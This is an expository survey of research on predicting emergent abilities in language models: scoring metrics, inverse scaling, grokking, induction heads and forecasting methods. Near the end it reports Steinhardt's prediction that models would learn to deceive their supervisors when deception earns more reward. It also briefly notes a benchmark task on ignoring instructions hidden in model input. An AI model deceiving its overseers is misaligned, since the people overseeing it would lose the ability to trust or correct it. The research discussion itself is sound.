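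Real scores for three-digit addition fit the explanation fairly well. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, quote accuracies of 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for one with 13 billion, and 80% for one with 175 billion. Accuracy therefore rises by about 21 points per tenfold increase in size in the first interval and 64 in the second, so progress seems to speed up. If each answer is treated as three independent digits, the accuracy per digit is the cube root of the score, or about 22%, 43% and 93%. That accuracy rises by 64 points per tenfold increase in the first interval and 44 in the second, so progress no longer speeds up. The series also has no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so a rise spread over that whole range would look just as sudden.

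Schaeffer and colleagues then checked a list of emergent abilities on BIG-Bench that Wei had compiled by hand, and found that over 92% of them appeared under two scoring rules. One requires an exact match with the right answer, and the other gives a point if the option the model ranks highest is correct. BIG-Bench often scores the same task in several ways, and the jumps rarely appeared under the other rules, so the figure doesn't merely reflect how common those two rules are. The researchers also produced jumps on purpose in image models, where nobody had reported any. For example, a network that gradually got better at recognising handwritten characters seemed to improve suddenly once it had to get several in a row right. This proves that a scoring rule can create a jump, but not that one did so in every case on Wei's list.

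### What the explanation leaves unpredictable

Many readers took the paper as good news for forecasters. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI covered it in *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, which included the heading "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable". Schaeffer and colleagues were more careful, writing that language models might still have emergent abilities and that only some of the earlier claims appeared to be mirages.

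To predict success on a whole task, a forecaster has to know how many steps it has, how accurate the model will be on each, and whether the errors are independent. Independence can matter a great deal. On a ten-step task, a model with a per-step accuracy of 0.80 succeeds 11% of the time if its errors are independent. If it instead either understands the task and gets every step right or misunderstands it and gets every step wrong, it succeeds 80% of the time. Two forecasters who agree on the smooth curve could therefore differ sevenfold in their predictions. A model that corrects its own mistakes would also succeed more often than a calculation assuming independent errors predicts.

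Partial credit can also be the wrong thing to measure. Someone who asks for a working program usually has little use for one that is 95% correct. If a task takes ten steps, raising per-step accuracy from 0.90 to 0.99 turns a tool that usually fails into one that usually works, so its usefulness jumps even though the model has improved gradually. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric depends on what people want, and *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) makes a similar point, that a metric should be judged by what it implies about mastery of the task as well as by whether it is continuous. For forecasting, it makes sense to track both measures, because the smooth one gives earlier warning and the strict one is often closer to what forecasters want to predict.

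### Jumps that survive a smoother measure

Changing the metric doesn't remove every threshold. Du and colleagues trained more than 30 language models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, then plotted the models' scores on 12 tasks against training loss instead of size. Models with the same loss did about equally well, whatever their size. On eight of the tasks, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, two sets of exam questions and two of maths word problems, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb.

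For the exam questions, the researchers repeated the analysis with two continuous measures. The probability the model gave to the right option had the same threshold. The second measure, the Brier score, adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. It fell faster when training loss was below the threshold, but it was already falling when the loss was above it.

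That early fall needn't mean that the models were learning the answers. A model that knows nothing about a four-option question has an average Brier score of 1.5 if it puts all its confidence on a random option, but 0.75 if it gives every option 25%. This weakens one of Schaeffer and colleagues' experiments, in which the jumps in the scores of Google's LaMDA models disappeared under the Brier score. Some of that smooth improvement may have come from the models becoming less overconfident.

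Du and colleagues found a bend in the curve more than a leap, since scores rose gradually once the loss was below 2.2. A bend is still bad for extrapolation, though. They trained 28 of their smaller models on at most 500 billion tokens, and all of these stayed close to chance on the four hard tasks. Anyone with only those models would have had a good loss curve but no sign of the improvement to come. The 2.2 threshold wouldn't have helped with other models either, because loss depends on the text and on how the developer splits it into tokens.

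*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation that differs from both Wei's and Schaeffer's, based on random variation between training runs. Researchers usually train one model at each size. Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds of small models, and among models of the same size they varied only the random seed, which sets a model's starting parameters and the order of its training examples. The models were trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, most models either did well or failed, with few in between. Depending on the seeds, a plot of score against model size could therefore show a smooth curve or a sudden jump.

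Suppose a successful model scores 90%, a failed one scores 0%, and the share of models that succeed rises across four sizes from 20% to 40%, 60% and 80%. The average score then rises evenly, from 18% to 36%, 54% and 72%. But the most common score jumps from 0% to 90% between the second size and the third, and a developer who trains one model at each size might see the jump anywhere. Each model's jump is real, but the chance of a jump changes smoothly with size. No single-layer model ever managed the longer sums, so there was also a minimum size. Successful models began to appear at sizes well below those at which most models succeeded.

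The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of loss. They also found two clusters in a real language model, the half-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5. They made 80 copies, randomly reset the last layer of each, and trained them further on news text mixed with exam questions. With 5% exam questions, most copies scored near zero. With 10%, some still scored near zero while others reached at least the 25% expected from guessing. Above 20%, all of them reached at least that level. A score near zero on a four-option test means that the model isn't answering in the right format, so the jump was mainly in learning how to answer a multiple-choice question. It is less clear whether a large model trained from scratch would vary as much, and few people could afford to find out. If it does, a forecast for a single large training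 run should give both the probability that the ability appears and the expected score if it does.

Researchers have not settled the dispute. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once, including word length and vocabulary, and interprets them as a sign of real reorganisation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. A mixed answer seems most likely, because strict scoring explains many of the jumps on the 2022 list, especially in arithmetic, but does not easily explain the evidence from exam questions and repeated training runs.

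### From loss to a multiple-choice answer

Schaeffer himself soon published evidence that smooth metrics are not enough. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, asked why loss is so much easier to predict than scores on downstream tasks, which are tasks on which researchers test a model after training. They studied multiple-choice questions, where it is possible to follow every step of the calculation:

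1. The model assigns a log probability to the text of the correct answer, out of everything it could have written next.
2. Taking the exponential turns this into an ordinary probability.
3. The tester discards everything except the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1.
4. The model gets a point if the correct option has the highest probability, and nothing otherwise.

Across five model families and twelve benchmarks, the researchers measured how strongly the result of each step correlated with training compute on each question. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions at the first step. The second step keeps the models in the same order, so it didn't change rank correlations. After the third step, only about 40% of the questions were still above 0.75, and the fourth reduced the share further.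 Other benchmarks followed a similar pattern.

The third step weakens the link between training loss and task score because it depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers too. Schaeffer and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns a probability of 0.4 to the correct one of four options. If it spreads the remaining 0.6 evenly, each wrong option gets 0.2 and the model answers correctly. If it puts the whole 0.6 on one wrong option, it answers incorrectly, even though the probability of the correct answer is the same.

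A model can even get better at step 1 and worse at step 4. The following numbers are invented:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct option | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Probabilities of the three wrong options | 0.01, 0.005, 0.005 | 0.05, 0.005, 0.005 |
| Loss on the correct option | 3.91 | 3.22 |
| Correct option's share after rescaling | 50% | 40% |
| Result | Right | Wrong |

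This could happen if the question asks for a capital city and the larger model has learned that the answer must be a city, but not which one. It then gives more probability to both the correct city and a famous wrong one. In the real data, the probabilities of correct and incorrect options both tended to rise with compute. But for a given probability of the correct option, the probability of the wrong ones could vary by many orders of magnitude.

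Schaeffer and colleagues argue that such accidents don't cancel out over thousands of questions, because shifting probability between two wrong options usually leaves accuracy unchanged but sometimes flips the answer, and nothing guarantees that the flips balance. The Brier score doesn't fix this, since it also depends on the wrong options. In 2023, Schaeffer and two colleagues had recommended continuous metrics as probably better for forecasting. The later work adds that a smooth metric can still be hard to predict.

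"Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?" suggests fitting a separate trend for each wrong option on each question, but leaves open whether anyone can extrapolate those trends accurately. Its analysis covers only multiple-choice tests and models with up to 13 billion parameters. The same calculation doesn't apply to open-ended tasks, because they have no short list of wrong answers. Forecasters still need to know more than the probability of one correct reply for those tasks.

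### Scores that fall before they rise

Sometimes a lower loss goes with a worse score, which researchers call inverse scaling. To find examples, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, ran a public contest with cash prizes. They received 99 submissions and gave awards to 11 tasks, though none met the standard for the two higher prizes. People found the winning tasks easy. The researchers proposed four causes:

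- **Memory overrides the instructions.** In one task, the model has to repeat a sentence that contains a typing error. Larger models more often corrected the error.
- **The model imitates flaws in its training text.** In a logic task, it has to infer from "if P then Q" and "not Q" that P is false, which people often get wrong in writing.
- **An easier task distracts from the real one.** The contest included ordinary questions with the word "not" added, and larger models tended to answer the original question.
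- **The examples in the prompt mislead.** The model has to judge whether a bet was sensible. In all the examples the sensible bets also won, so it may learn to go by the result.

The first of these shows most clearly why loss can fall without the task score rising. Most sentences on the web don't contain that typing error, so learning to expect the correct spelling lowers a model's loss but also makes it fail the task.

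A forecaster who extended these downward trends would also have often been wrong. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested PaLM, which was trained with about five times as much compute as the largest model in the contest, on the 11 tasks. Only four still showed inverse scaling. On six, the score fell and then rose, and on one it rose throughout.

They suggest, as a speculative explanation, that medium-sized models have learned the distracting task, while large ones can also ignore it. The questions with an added "not" make a simple example. Suppose there are two options, the model knows the answer to the original question with probability k, and it notices the "not" with probability n. If it doesn't know the answer, it guesses. If it knows the answer, it is right only when it notices the "not". Its accuracy is then

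(1 − k)/2 + kn

A small model with k = 0 scores 50%. A medium one with k = 0.8 and n = 0.1 scores 18%. A large one with k = 0.95 and n = 0.9 scores 88%. Both skills improved throughout, but the score fell by 32 points before it rose by 70. A forecaster would have predicted the turn by projecting k and n separately, but not from the first two scores alone. On the real task, the recovery was much weaker, and even the best PaLM model scored only near chance. On several tasks, the largest model did no better than the smallest.

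Adding one worked example to the prompt also eliminated inverse scaling on all four remaining tasks. Score trends therefore partly reflect how well the prompt suits the model.

Trends can also turn downward. McKenzie and colleagues found that performance first improved with scale and then got worse on a contest task where the model had to ignore instructions hidden in its input. This is more worrying for safety, because tests on small models would suggest that the problem is going away. Zhao and colleagues add that a dip can come from chance. In one of their counting tasks, the average score fell over a range of sizes because fewer models succeeded, even though the successful ones kept improving.

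More recently, *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identified 115 problems, out of 1,485 from five benchmarks, on which models with up to 10 billion parameters beat models with at least 70 billion. The small models averaged 66% on them and the large ones 42%. The size of the gap proves little, because the researchers selected problems on which small models did better, and some of those results will be flukes. Still, the 115 problems make up 7.7% of a set drawn from ordinary benchmarks, a reminder that the average score can rise with model size while scores on many individual problems fall.

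### How often scores follow the loss

The cases so far come from people who were looking for odd behaviour, so they don't tell a forecaster how common it is. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, tried to find out. They took 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues, who had trained language models of different sizes on several collections of text. For each task, they checked whether the score followed a simple curve,

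score = a × e^(c × loss) + b

where the loss is the model's loss on text held back from training, and a, b and c are constants to fit. If this holds, a forecaster can fit the curve to small models and read off the score of a larger one. It held closely for 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%. Lourie and colleagues sorted the other 28 into five types:

| Type | What happens to the score as loss falls |
|---|---|
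| Inverse | It gets worse |
| Nonmonotonic | It changes direction at least once |
| Noisy | It improves, but with a lot of scatter |
| Trendless | It shows no clear pattern |
| Breakthrough | It stays low, rises steeply and levels off |

A forecaster who assumed without checking that a task would follow the loss would have been wrong more often than right on these 46 tasks. But the 39% is not a success rate for forecasts in general. The breakthrough tasks do improve with scale, and a forecaster who expected an S-shaped curve might predict some of them, though it is hard to predict where the steep part will begin. The noisy tasks might look regular with more test questions. The 46 tasks include well-known benchmarks, but they are not a random sample of what people want from AI.

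Some of the irregularity came from the testing, not the models. Lourie and colleagues compared results on 10 tasks that appeared in two studies with different models and test procedures. Performance on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, changed direction in the first study, which used fewer answer options, but followed a clean curve in the second. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend over the wider range of losses in the first study but not in the second, where the models' losses were too close together to reveal one.

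The choice of text for measuring loss also mattered. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, one training collection seemed to give better results for the same loss when the researchers measured loss on web text, but the other gave better results when they measured it on computer code. The score at a given loss therefore depends on the model and on the text used to measure its loss.

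Trends are clearer when scores are averaged over many tasks. Gadre and colleagues found this after combining dozens of benchmarks, as Schaeffer and colleagues note in their 2024 paper. It is therefore reasonable to extrapolate an index of general capability. Such an index is much less useful for predicting when models will acquire one particular ability, such as a dangerous one, because the average may hide irregular progress on that ability.

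### Predicting large runs from small ones

Developers face a practical version of this problem whenever they plan an expensive training run. *Small-Scale Experiments*, which Lourie and Cho wrote with two researchers at Meta, gives more reason for optimism about the first half of the task, predicting loss. Laws fitted to small models have a poor record, but the paper finds that scaling laws hold for models with as few as 4 million parameters, as long as researchers tune the hyperparameters, the settings such as the learning rate that a developer chooses before training.

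The researchers needed a lot of tuning to find their law, which they fitted to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested on models of up to 268 million. When they tried 4 random combinations of settings at each size, no law was visible. With 16 they still couldn't estimate it reliably, with 64 it was clear but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models need more tuning because good settings are rarer for them. Among models with 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best possible loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Badly tuned small models can therefore make a regular trend look irregular, which is another reason not to treat every failed fit as a fact about AI.

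Extrapolating much further is riskier. When the researchers repeated the fit with separate samples of 128 runs at each small size, the curves agreed near the data but diverged further out, mostly because each gave a different estimate of the irreducible loss. This problem arose when they compared two language model designs that differ in where they place a step called normalisation. The design that was worse at every tested size was predicted to overtake the other eventually if each had its own irreducible loss, but never if they shared one. The data fitted both assumptions about equally well, so the forecast for very large models depended on which one the researchers chose. They preferred the design that did better near the data and was easier to tune.

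For the second half of the task, predicting abilities from loss, *Small-Scale Experiments* relies on earlier evidence that models trained on the same data have the same abilities at the same loss, even if their size or design differs. Du and colleagues' results fit this. A developer can therefore use loss to choose the better of two designs without knowing what either will be able to do. But the relationship no longer holds when the data changes, and developers often change their data. It also doesn't show which abilities will come with a loss that no model has reached yet. The researchers could check it only on tests easy enough for tiny models to beat chance, such as simple science questions, and the abilities those tests measure are unlikely to surprise anyone.

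### Whether a jump is emergence

Krakauer and colleagues object to the word "emergence" itself. All three are affiliated with the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for the study of complex systems. In that field, emergence means that a system has become organised in a way that allows a new and simpler description, whether the change was sudden or gradual. For example, an engineer can predict the flow of water from a few quantities, such as pressure and density, without tracking individual molecules.

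By that standard, a surprising jump in a test score is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of a computer program that fails completely until the programmer writes the last part and then works perfectly, which nobody would call emergence. A language model might be similar, because training adjusts its parameters to fit a vast amount of human writing and may put the ability in bit by bit. The researchers also question the comparison with physical phase transitions, because water freezes as one simple quantity, temperature, changes, while the "scale" of a language model combines its parameters with a very complicated body of text.

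They list five signs of emergence, and say that at least some of them should be present:

- growth in the number of parts leads to a new organisation with a simpler description;
- the system changes abruptly into such an organisation;
- it builds compressed internal representations and uses them;
- it finds new basic elements in which to encode what it has learned;
- it can apply what it learned on one task to different ones.

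All but the last require evidence about the inside of the network. Even the last requires more than a benchmark score, because a model may have memorised similar examples. Krakauer and colleagues think some studies of network internals come close, but that the evidence for emergent abilities in language models is incomplete.

Not everyone who studies emergence agrees. *Emergence* (2025), a review that ranges from physics to sociology, adopts Wei and colleagues' definition and credits them with making the talk of a phase transition rigorous. That credit seems too generous, given how much of the 2022 evidence depended on how the tasks were scored. But the choice of definition matters little to a forecaster who only wants to know whether the next model will pass a test, because the jumps are just as surprising under Krakauer and colleagues' stricter one. It matters more for a forecast based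 on how the network works. If researchers found a simple description of how a network adds numbers, they could ask what network size and training that method needs, instead of waiting for the score to change.

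## What changes inside a network when an ability appears

### Addition on a clock

Researchers have worked out in detail how one small network adds numbers, and their description explains grokking, the abrupt, late jump in accuracy on unseen examples that Steinhardt counted among the phase transitions. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported it in *Grokking*, in networks that had to fill in the blanks of a mathematical table, much like solving a Sudoku. Each number was represented by an arbitrary symbol, with no indication that 5 comes after 4.

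The delay before the jump depended heavily on how much of the table the network had seen. On one task, when the training examples covered 25% to 30% of the table, each percentage point removed lengthened the median training time by 40% to 50%, so going from 30% to 25% would make it five to eight times as long. With much more data, the delay largely disappeared. On a few operations, the networks memorised their examples but never generalised in the time allowed. Someone watching only the accuracy on unseen examples would have seen the same flat line whether or not the network was about to generalise.

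*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) looks inside a network that was learning modular addition. This is the addition we do on a clock, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. The clock in the paper had 113 hours, so 100 + 50 = 37. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The researchers also used weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, so a parameter stays large only if it helps lower the loss.

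The network soon got all its training pairs right, but it took about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data) to get the others right too. From its parameters, the researchers worked out its method:

1. It places each number a on a circle, at the angle 2πka/113, by storing the sine and cosine of that angle. The frequency k is the number of times the numbers from 0 to 112 wind around the circle.
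2. It combines the two points with school trigonometry, such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, to get the point for a + b. A full turn leads back to the same point, so totals above 112 wrap around automatically.
3. For every possible answer c, it computes cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is 1 for the right answer and less for all others.
4. It does this for five frequencies, adds up the results and picks the answer with the highest total.

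A single frequency would barely separate the right answer from some wrong ones. With k = 14, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998. If the network's five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) count equally, the right answer scores 5 and that wrong one scores about 1.4.

To check their description, the researchers deleted the five frequencies from the network's output, and its performance fell to chance. When they deleted all the other frequencies instead, performance improved slightly.

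### Gradual change beneath the jump

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the method, they could measure how much of it was in place at earlier points in training. They defined two progress measures, quantities that change smoothly before a jump. Restricted loss is the loss when the output keeps only the five frequencies, and it measures how well the clock method works by itself. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed from the output, which shows how well the network can do from memory.

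| Epochs | Phase | Training loss | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Memorisation | Falls | High | Falls | High |
| 1,400–9,400 | Circuit formation | Low | High | Rises | Starts to fall |
| 9,400–14,000 | Clean-up | Low | Drops suddenly | Levels off | Keeps falling |

For 8,000 epochs, the ordinary scores barely moved while the network built a circuit, a group of parameters that together carry out the clock method. The network still contained the memorised answers, which worked for the training pairs but interfered with the right answer on unseen ones. As the circuit got better at answering the training pairs, the memorised answers did less to lower the loss, and weight decay removed them. Test accuracy jumped during this clean-up, after the network had learned the general method.

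Weight decay is probably not the only possible cause of grokking. Nanda and colleagues' networks grokked only with weight decay or something similar, but Power and colleagues' most extreme example grokked without either.

It is less clear how much of this applies to language models. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) points out that these models train on most of their text only once, and that researchers test them on tasks quite unlike next-token prediction, so the usual comparison of training and test accuracy doesn't work. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) found a similar delay in models with 35 to 130 million parameters. These models learned to judge grammar first in sentences with phrases from their training text, and only later in sentences without such phrases.

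The pattern can also occur without memorisation. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025), networks that saw each example only once did badly on both training and test examples while they gradually built up useful internal features, then suddenly mastered the task. A model can therefore make progress while its score stays flat, even when it has no memorised answers to remove.

### Induction heads

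Early in training, language models go through an abrupt change involving attention heads, the parts of a model that bring in information from earlier tokens. Suppose a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the word "Mrs" appears again. One head has already added information to each token about the token before it, so the model's representation of "Dursley" includes the fact that it followed "Mrs". A head in a later layer, called an induction head, uses this information to locate "Dursley" and make it more likely as the next word. The same procedure works for any pair of tokens, including a name that did not appear in the model's training data.

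In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) followed 34 models through training. They measured in-context learning, a model's ability to use what it has just read, as the loss on the 50th token of a text minus the loss on the 500th. Before the models had read about 2.5 billion tokens, the difference was less than 0.15 nats (the unit of loss when it is calculated with natural logarithms). By 5 billion tokens it was about 0.4, and it stayed there. The extra context therefore raised the typical probability of the right token by at most 16% before the change and by about 49% after it.

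Induction heads formed in the same window. Models also became worse at some predictions, as one would expect if they were copying earlier text. After two mentions of "Mrs Dursley", they assigned a lower probability to the first "Mrs Potter" than before the heads formed.

The timing alone doesn't prove that induction heads caused the improvement, so the researchers tested this by changing the models. An induction head normally needs two layers, and models with one layer never improved much. When the researchers changed the design so that a single layer could form an induction head, one-layer models improved too, and deeper models improved earlier. In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning. For large models, the evidence is mostly correlational and in some cases comes from only 15 points in training.

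This change appears as a small bump in the loss curve of a single training run. Forecasters extend a different curve, a smooth one that compares the final losses of models of different sizes. For large models, the bump comes 1% to 2% of the way through training, long before anyone measures the final loss.

Induction heads also don't fully explain GPT-3's few-shot learning. The 0.4-nat improvement was about the same for models of many sizes, while few-shot scores in the GPT-3 family rose steeply with size. Olsson and colleagues suggest that the same heads can match patterns more loosely, which may account for some of the more advanced behaviour. Forecasters who had known about induction heads in 2019 might have expected models to copy patterns from a prompt, but would still have had to guess how useful this would become.

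### Many small jumps in one smooth curve

If single abilities appear suddenly, one might expect loss to fall in visible steps. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, explain why it needn't. They suppose that a model's knowledge consists of many separate skills, which they call quanta, and that a model either has a given skill or lacks it. Some skills are useful much more often than others, and models learn the most useful ones first. The share of predictions that need the k-th most common skill follows a power law:

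p(k) ∝ k^(−(α+1))

If every skill lowers the loss by the same amount each time a prediction needs it, a model with the first n skills has a reducible loss roughly proportional to n^(−α), which is also a power law.

For an illustration, set α to 1, and let the loss on a prediction be 1 if the model lacks the skill and 0 if it has it:

| Skills learned | Average loss | Share of predictions that need the rarest of these skills |
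|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.392 | 61% |
| 10 | 0.058 | 0.61% |
| 100 | 0.0060 | 0.0061% |
| 1,000 | 0.00061 | 0.000061% |

About one prediction in 4,100 requires skill number 50. When the model learns it, the loss on those predictions falls from 1 to 0, but the average loss only falls from 0.0123 to 0.0120. Someone testing that skill sees it appear suddenly, even though the average loss shows nothing unusual. Real language models have a much smaller α. Michaud and colleagues measured 0.083 for the Pythia family of open models, so learning ten times as many skills removes only 17% of the reducible loss.

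They tested the idea on an artificial task with 500 subtasks. In each, the network had to compute whether three particular bits in a string of 100 contained an odd number of ones. The subtasks' frequencies followed a power law, so some were much more common than others. Networks learned each subtask suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly.

The evidence from real language models is weaker. Loss on some tokens dropped at one model size, but on most it improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues take this to mean that most predictions draw on many skills. That may be right, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since both sudden and gradual improvement fit it. They concede that learning might be simpler to describe as a smooth process.

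They also tried to find the skills in the smallest Pythia model, by grouping 10,000 correct predictions according to which parameters mattered for them. Some groups made sense, such as one for continuing a numbered sequence. The group sizes fell off with an exponent of about −1.24, compared with the −1.08 the theory predicts, but the uncertainty was at least 0.2.

If the theory is right, forecasters could use it to predict when abilities will appear. Suppose a model needs 1,000 relevant examples to learn a skill, and one token in ten million provides one. The model should then learn the skill after training on about ten billion tokens. In practice, it's hard to estimate how many examples a model needs to learn a skill such as finding a flaw in a program, or how often those examples appear in the training text.

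Skills also build on each other. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) criticises the model for treating skills as independent. It adds that the method for finding them works only after the fact and often returns groups that nobody can interpret. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the model predicts well how loss falls with network size but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training time.

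### Steinhardt's two principles

Nobody has a list of all the skills and their frequencies, so a forecaster needs a rougher guide to what might come next. Steinhardt has proposed two principles:

- If an ability would lower the training loss, it will probably emerge in future models, even if current ones show little of it.
- As models grow and train on more and better data, complex heuristics tend to replace simple ones.

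The first principle, that abilities which lower the training loss are likely to appear, fits several known cases. Few-shot learning lowers the loss because a model that can tell from the context what kind of task it is reading predicts the following tokens better. Arithmetic lowers it because the training text contains sums. But almost anything people do in writing would lower the loss at least a little, so the principle gives a very long list of candidate abilities without predicting when they will appear. The quantisation model would at least predict their order. Steinhardt also notes that a listed ability may never appear, because the loss may stop falling or other abilities may lower it instead.

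The second principle is meant for cases like chain-of-thought prompting, in which a person asks the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. This made small models perform worse and large ones perform better. Small models make too many mistakes in their reasoning, which lead to wrong answers, so they do better when they answer directly.

A simple calculation shows how that can happen. Suppose a problem takes five steps, and the model has to get all of them right. With invented numbers:

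| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy per step | 60% | 95% |
| Success with written reasoning | 8% | 77% |
| Success with a direct answer | 10% | 25% |

As models grow, written reasoning goes from slightly worse than direct answers to much better, although both methods improve throughout. A forecaster who had only followed direct answers, the better method for small models, would have missed most of the gain. It therefore makes sense to track methods that don't work yet and to estimate when they will overtake the current best one.

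In this example, people noticed that the other method had become better and changed their prompts. The switch can also happen inside a network. Steinhardt's example is the clean-up phase of grokking, when the clock method replaces a memorised table. He also used the two principles to predict that models would learn to deceive their supervisors where deception earns a higher reward.

### Fine-tuning a model that can't do the task yet

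Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to predict when a particular ability will appear, starting from models that score near chance. They found that fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on examples of one task, makes the ability appear in weaker models. With more examples, it appears in weaker models still.

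They took saved copies of a model with 3 billion parameters from different points in its training and fine-tuned them on different numbers of examples. For each number, they estimated the pretraining loss at which scores start to rise, and fitted the curve

E(D) = k(log D)^α + C

where E is that threshold, D is the number of examples, and k, α and C are constants. Extending the curve down to the few examples that fit in a prompt gives the threshold for a model without fine-tuning. The researchers then compared this prediction with larger models from the same family, which had 7 and 13 billion parameters.

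In all four of their tests, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 nats of the true one. To see how early the method works, they left out the later copies of the small model. The table shows the largest gap in compute between the models used for a successful prediction and the first model with the ability. The last column converts that gap into time, assuming the compute used in the largest training runs grows 4.5-fold a year, in line with the trend since 2010.

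| Test | Lead in compute | Lead in time |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times | 12 months |
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 3.9 times | 11 months |
| CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical) | 2.3 times | 7 months |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 1.9 times | 5 months |

An error of 0.1 nats isn't small, though. Under the illustrative scaling law with a floor of 1.7, lowering the loss from 2.2 to 2.1 takes more than four times as much compute. A prediction that barely counted as a success could therefore be off by as large a factor of compute as it was made in advance. Many of the errors were much smaller than 0.1 nats.

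Meta's largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of the problems in APPS, a hard programming test. Snell and colleagues also predicted that scores would start to rise at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but nobody could check this because there is no LLaMA 2 model of that size. The researchers don't know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change inside the model or brings out an ability that is already there.

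### Giving hints

A model that scores zero on a test may still succeed if someone shows it part of the solution. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, use this to obtain a measurable trend from models that are too weak for the original test. They give hints in three ways:

- they show the model the beginning of a worked solution;
- they show it the whole solution with some of the words hidden;
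- they combine its prediction for each token with that of a stronger model, the teacher.

Accuracy rises smoothly as hints get stronger, and a stronger hint has much the same effect as a larger model. The researchers therefore fit a single S-shaped curve to model size and hint strength together, then use it to predict accuracy for a large model with no hint.

They tested this on Delphi, a series of language models trained with the same recipe but different amounts of compute. Using a teacher and only models trained with up to 10²⁰ operations, they predicted the GSM8K score of a model trained with 10²³ operations to within 3 percentage points of its actual score, 25.9%. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same small models was off by 13 points. The thousandfold gap in compute equals between four and five years of growth in the largest training runs, but the forecast would hold that long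 only if developers kept the same recipe, which they don't.

Across all model families and tests, the median error was 4.3 points with hints and 21 without. In one case, an ordinary curve fitted to the scores of two small Qwen2.5 models predicted nearly 100% for a larger model, which actually scored 12%. The prediction with hints was off by 3 points.

The method needs careful measurement. For Delphi, the researchers trained several models of most sizes, each with a different random seed, and averaged their results. With only one seed per size, the average error rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points. This agrees with Zhao and colleagues' finding that chance differences between training runs can make an ability seem to appear early or late. The method also needs a correct worked solution for each problem, and the researchers expect it to become harder to build such tests before models can solve them.

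### Predicting a coding agent from its base model

Developers have a related problem after pretraining, when they must decide which base model to turn into a coding agent. Base models usually can't operate the agent's tools, so they score close to zero on agent tests even if they have the programming knowledge.

Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026), in *Before They Can Solve*, get around this with records of successful work by stronger agents. They replay each record and run the task's tests after every change to the code to find the step that solved the problem. They then put the base model in the position just before that step and measure the probability it gives to the successful action, as well as how often it picks that action over three alternatives that fail the tests. They also have the model write its own next step several times and run the tests to see whether any attempt works.

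The researchers compared these measures with the scores of ten models on SWE-bench Verified after agent training. The rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, were between about 0.87 and 0.99. With ten models, swapping three separate pairs of neighbours in an otherwise matching order gives a correlation of 0.964. Scores on HumanEval, an older test of writing short programs, had a correlation of −0.39, so choosing models by those scores would have been worse than choosing at random.

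The method predicts only how the models will rank after the next stage of training, and gives no scores or dates. The sample of ten models is small, and SWE-bench Verified is a flawed measure of programming skill, although the ranking also held up well on a version with other programming languages. The main obstacle to forecasting new abilities this way is that the method needs a record of success, so some model must already be able to do the task before the method can predict which base model could learn it.

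### Before and after the event

Researchers understood most of these changes only after they happened. GPT-3 learned from examples in a prompt two years before Olsson and colleagues published their explanation of how it did so. Nanda and colleagues needed the finished network to know which five frequencies to track, and they wrote that they had no general way to predict when a jump would come. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on network internals, says that researchers usually analyse the completed mechanism first and then apply the measure to earlier points in training.

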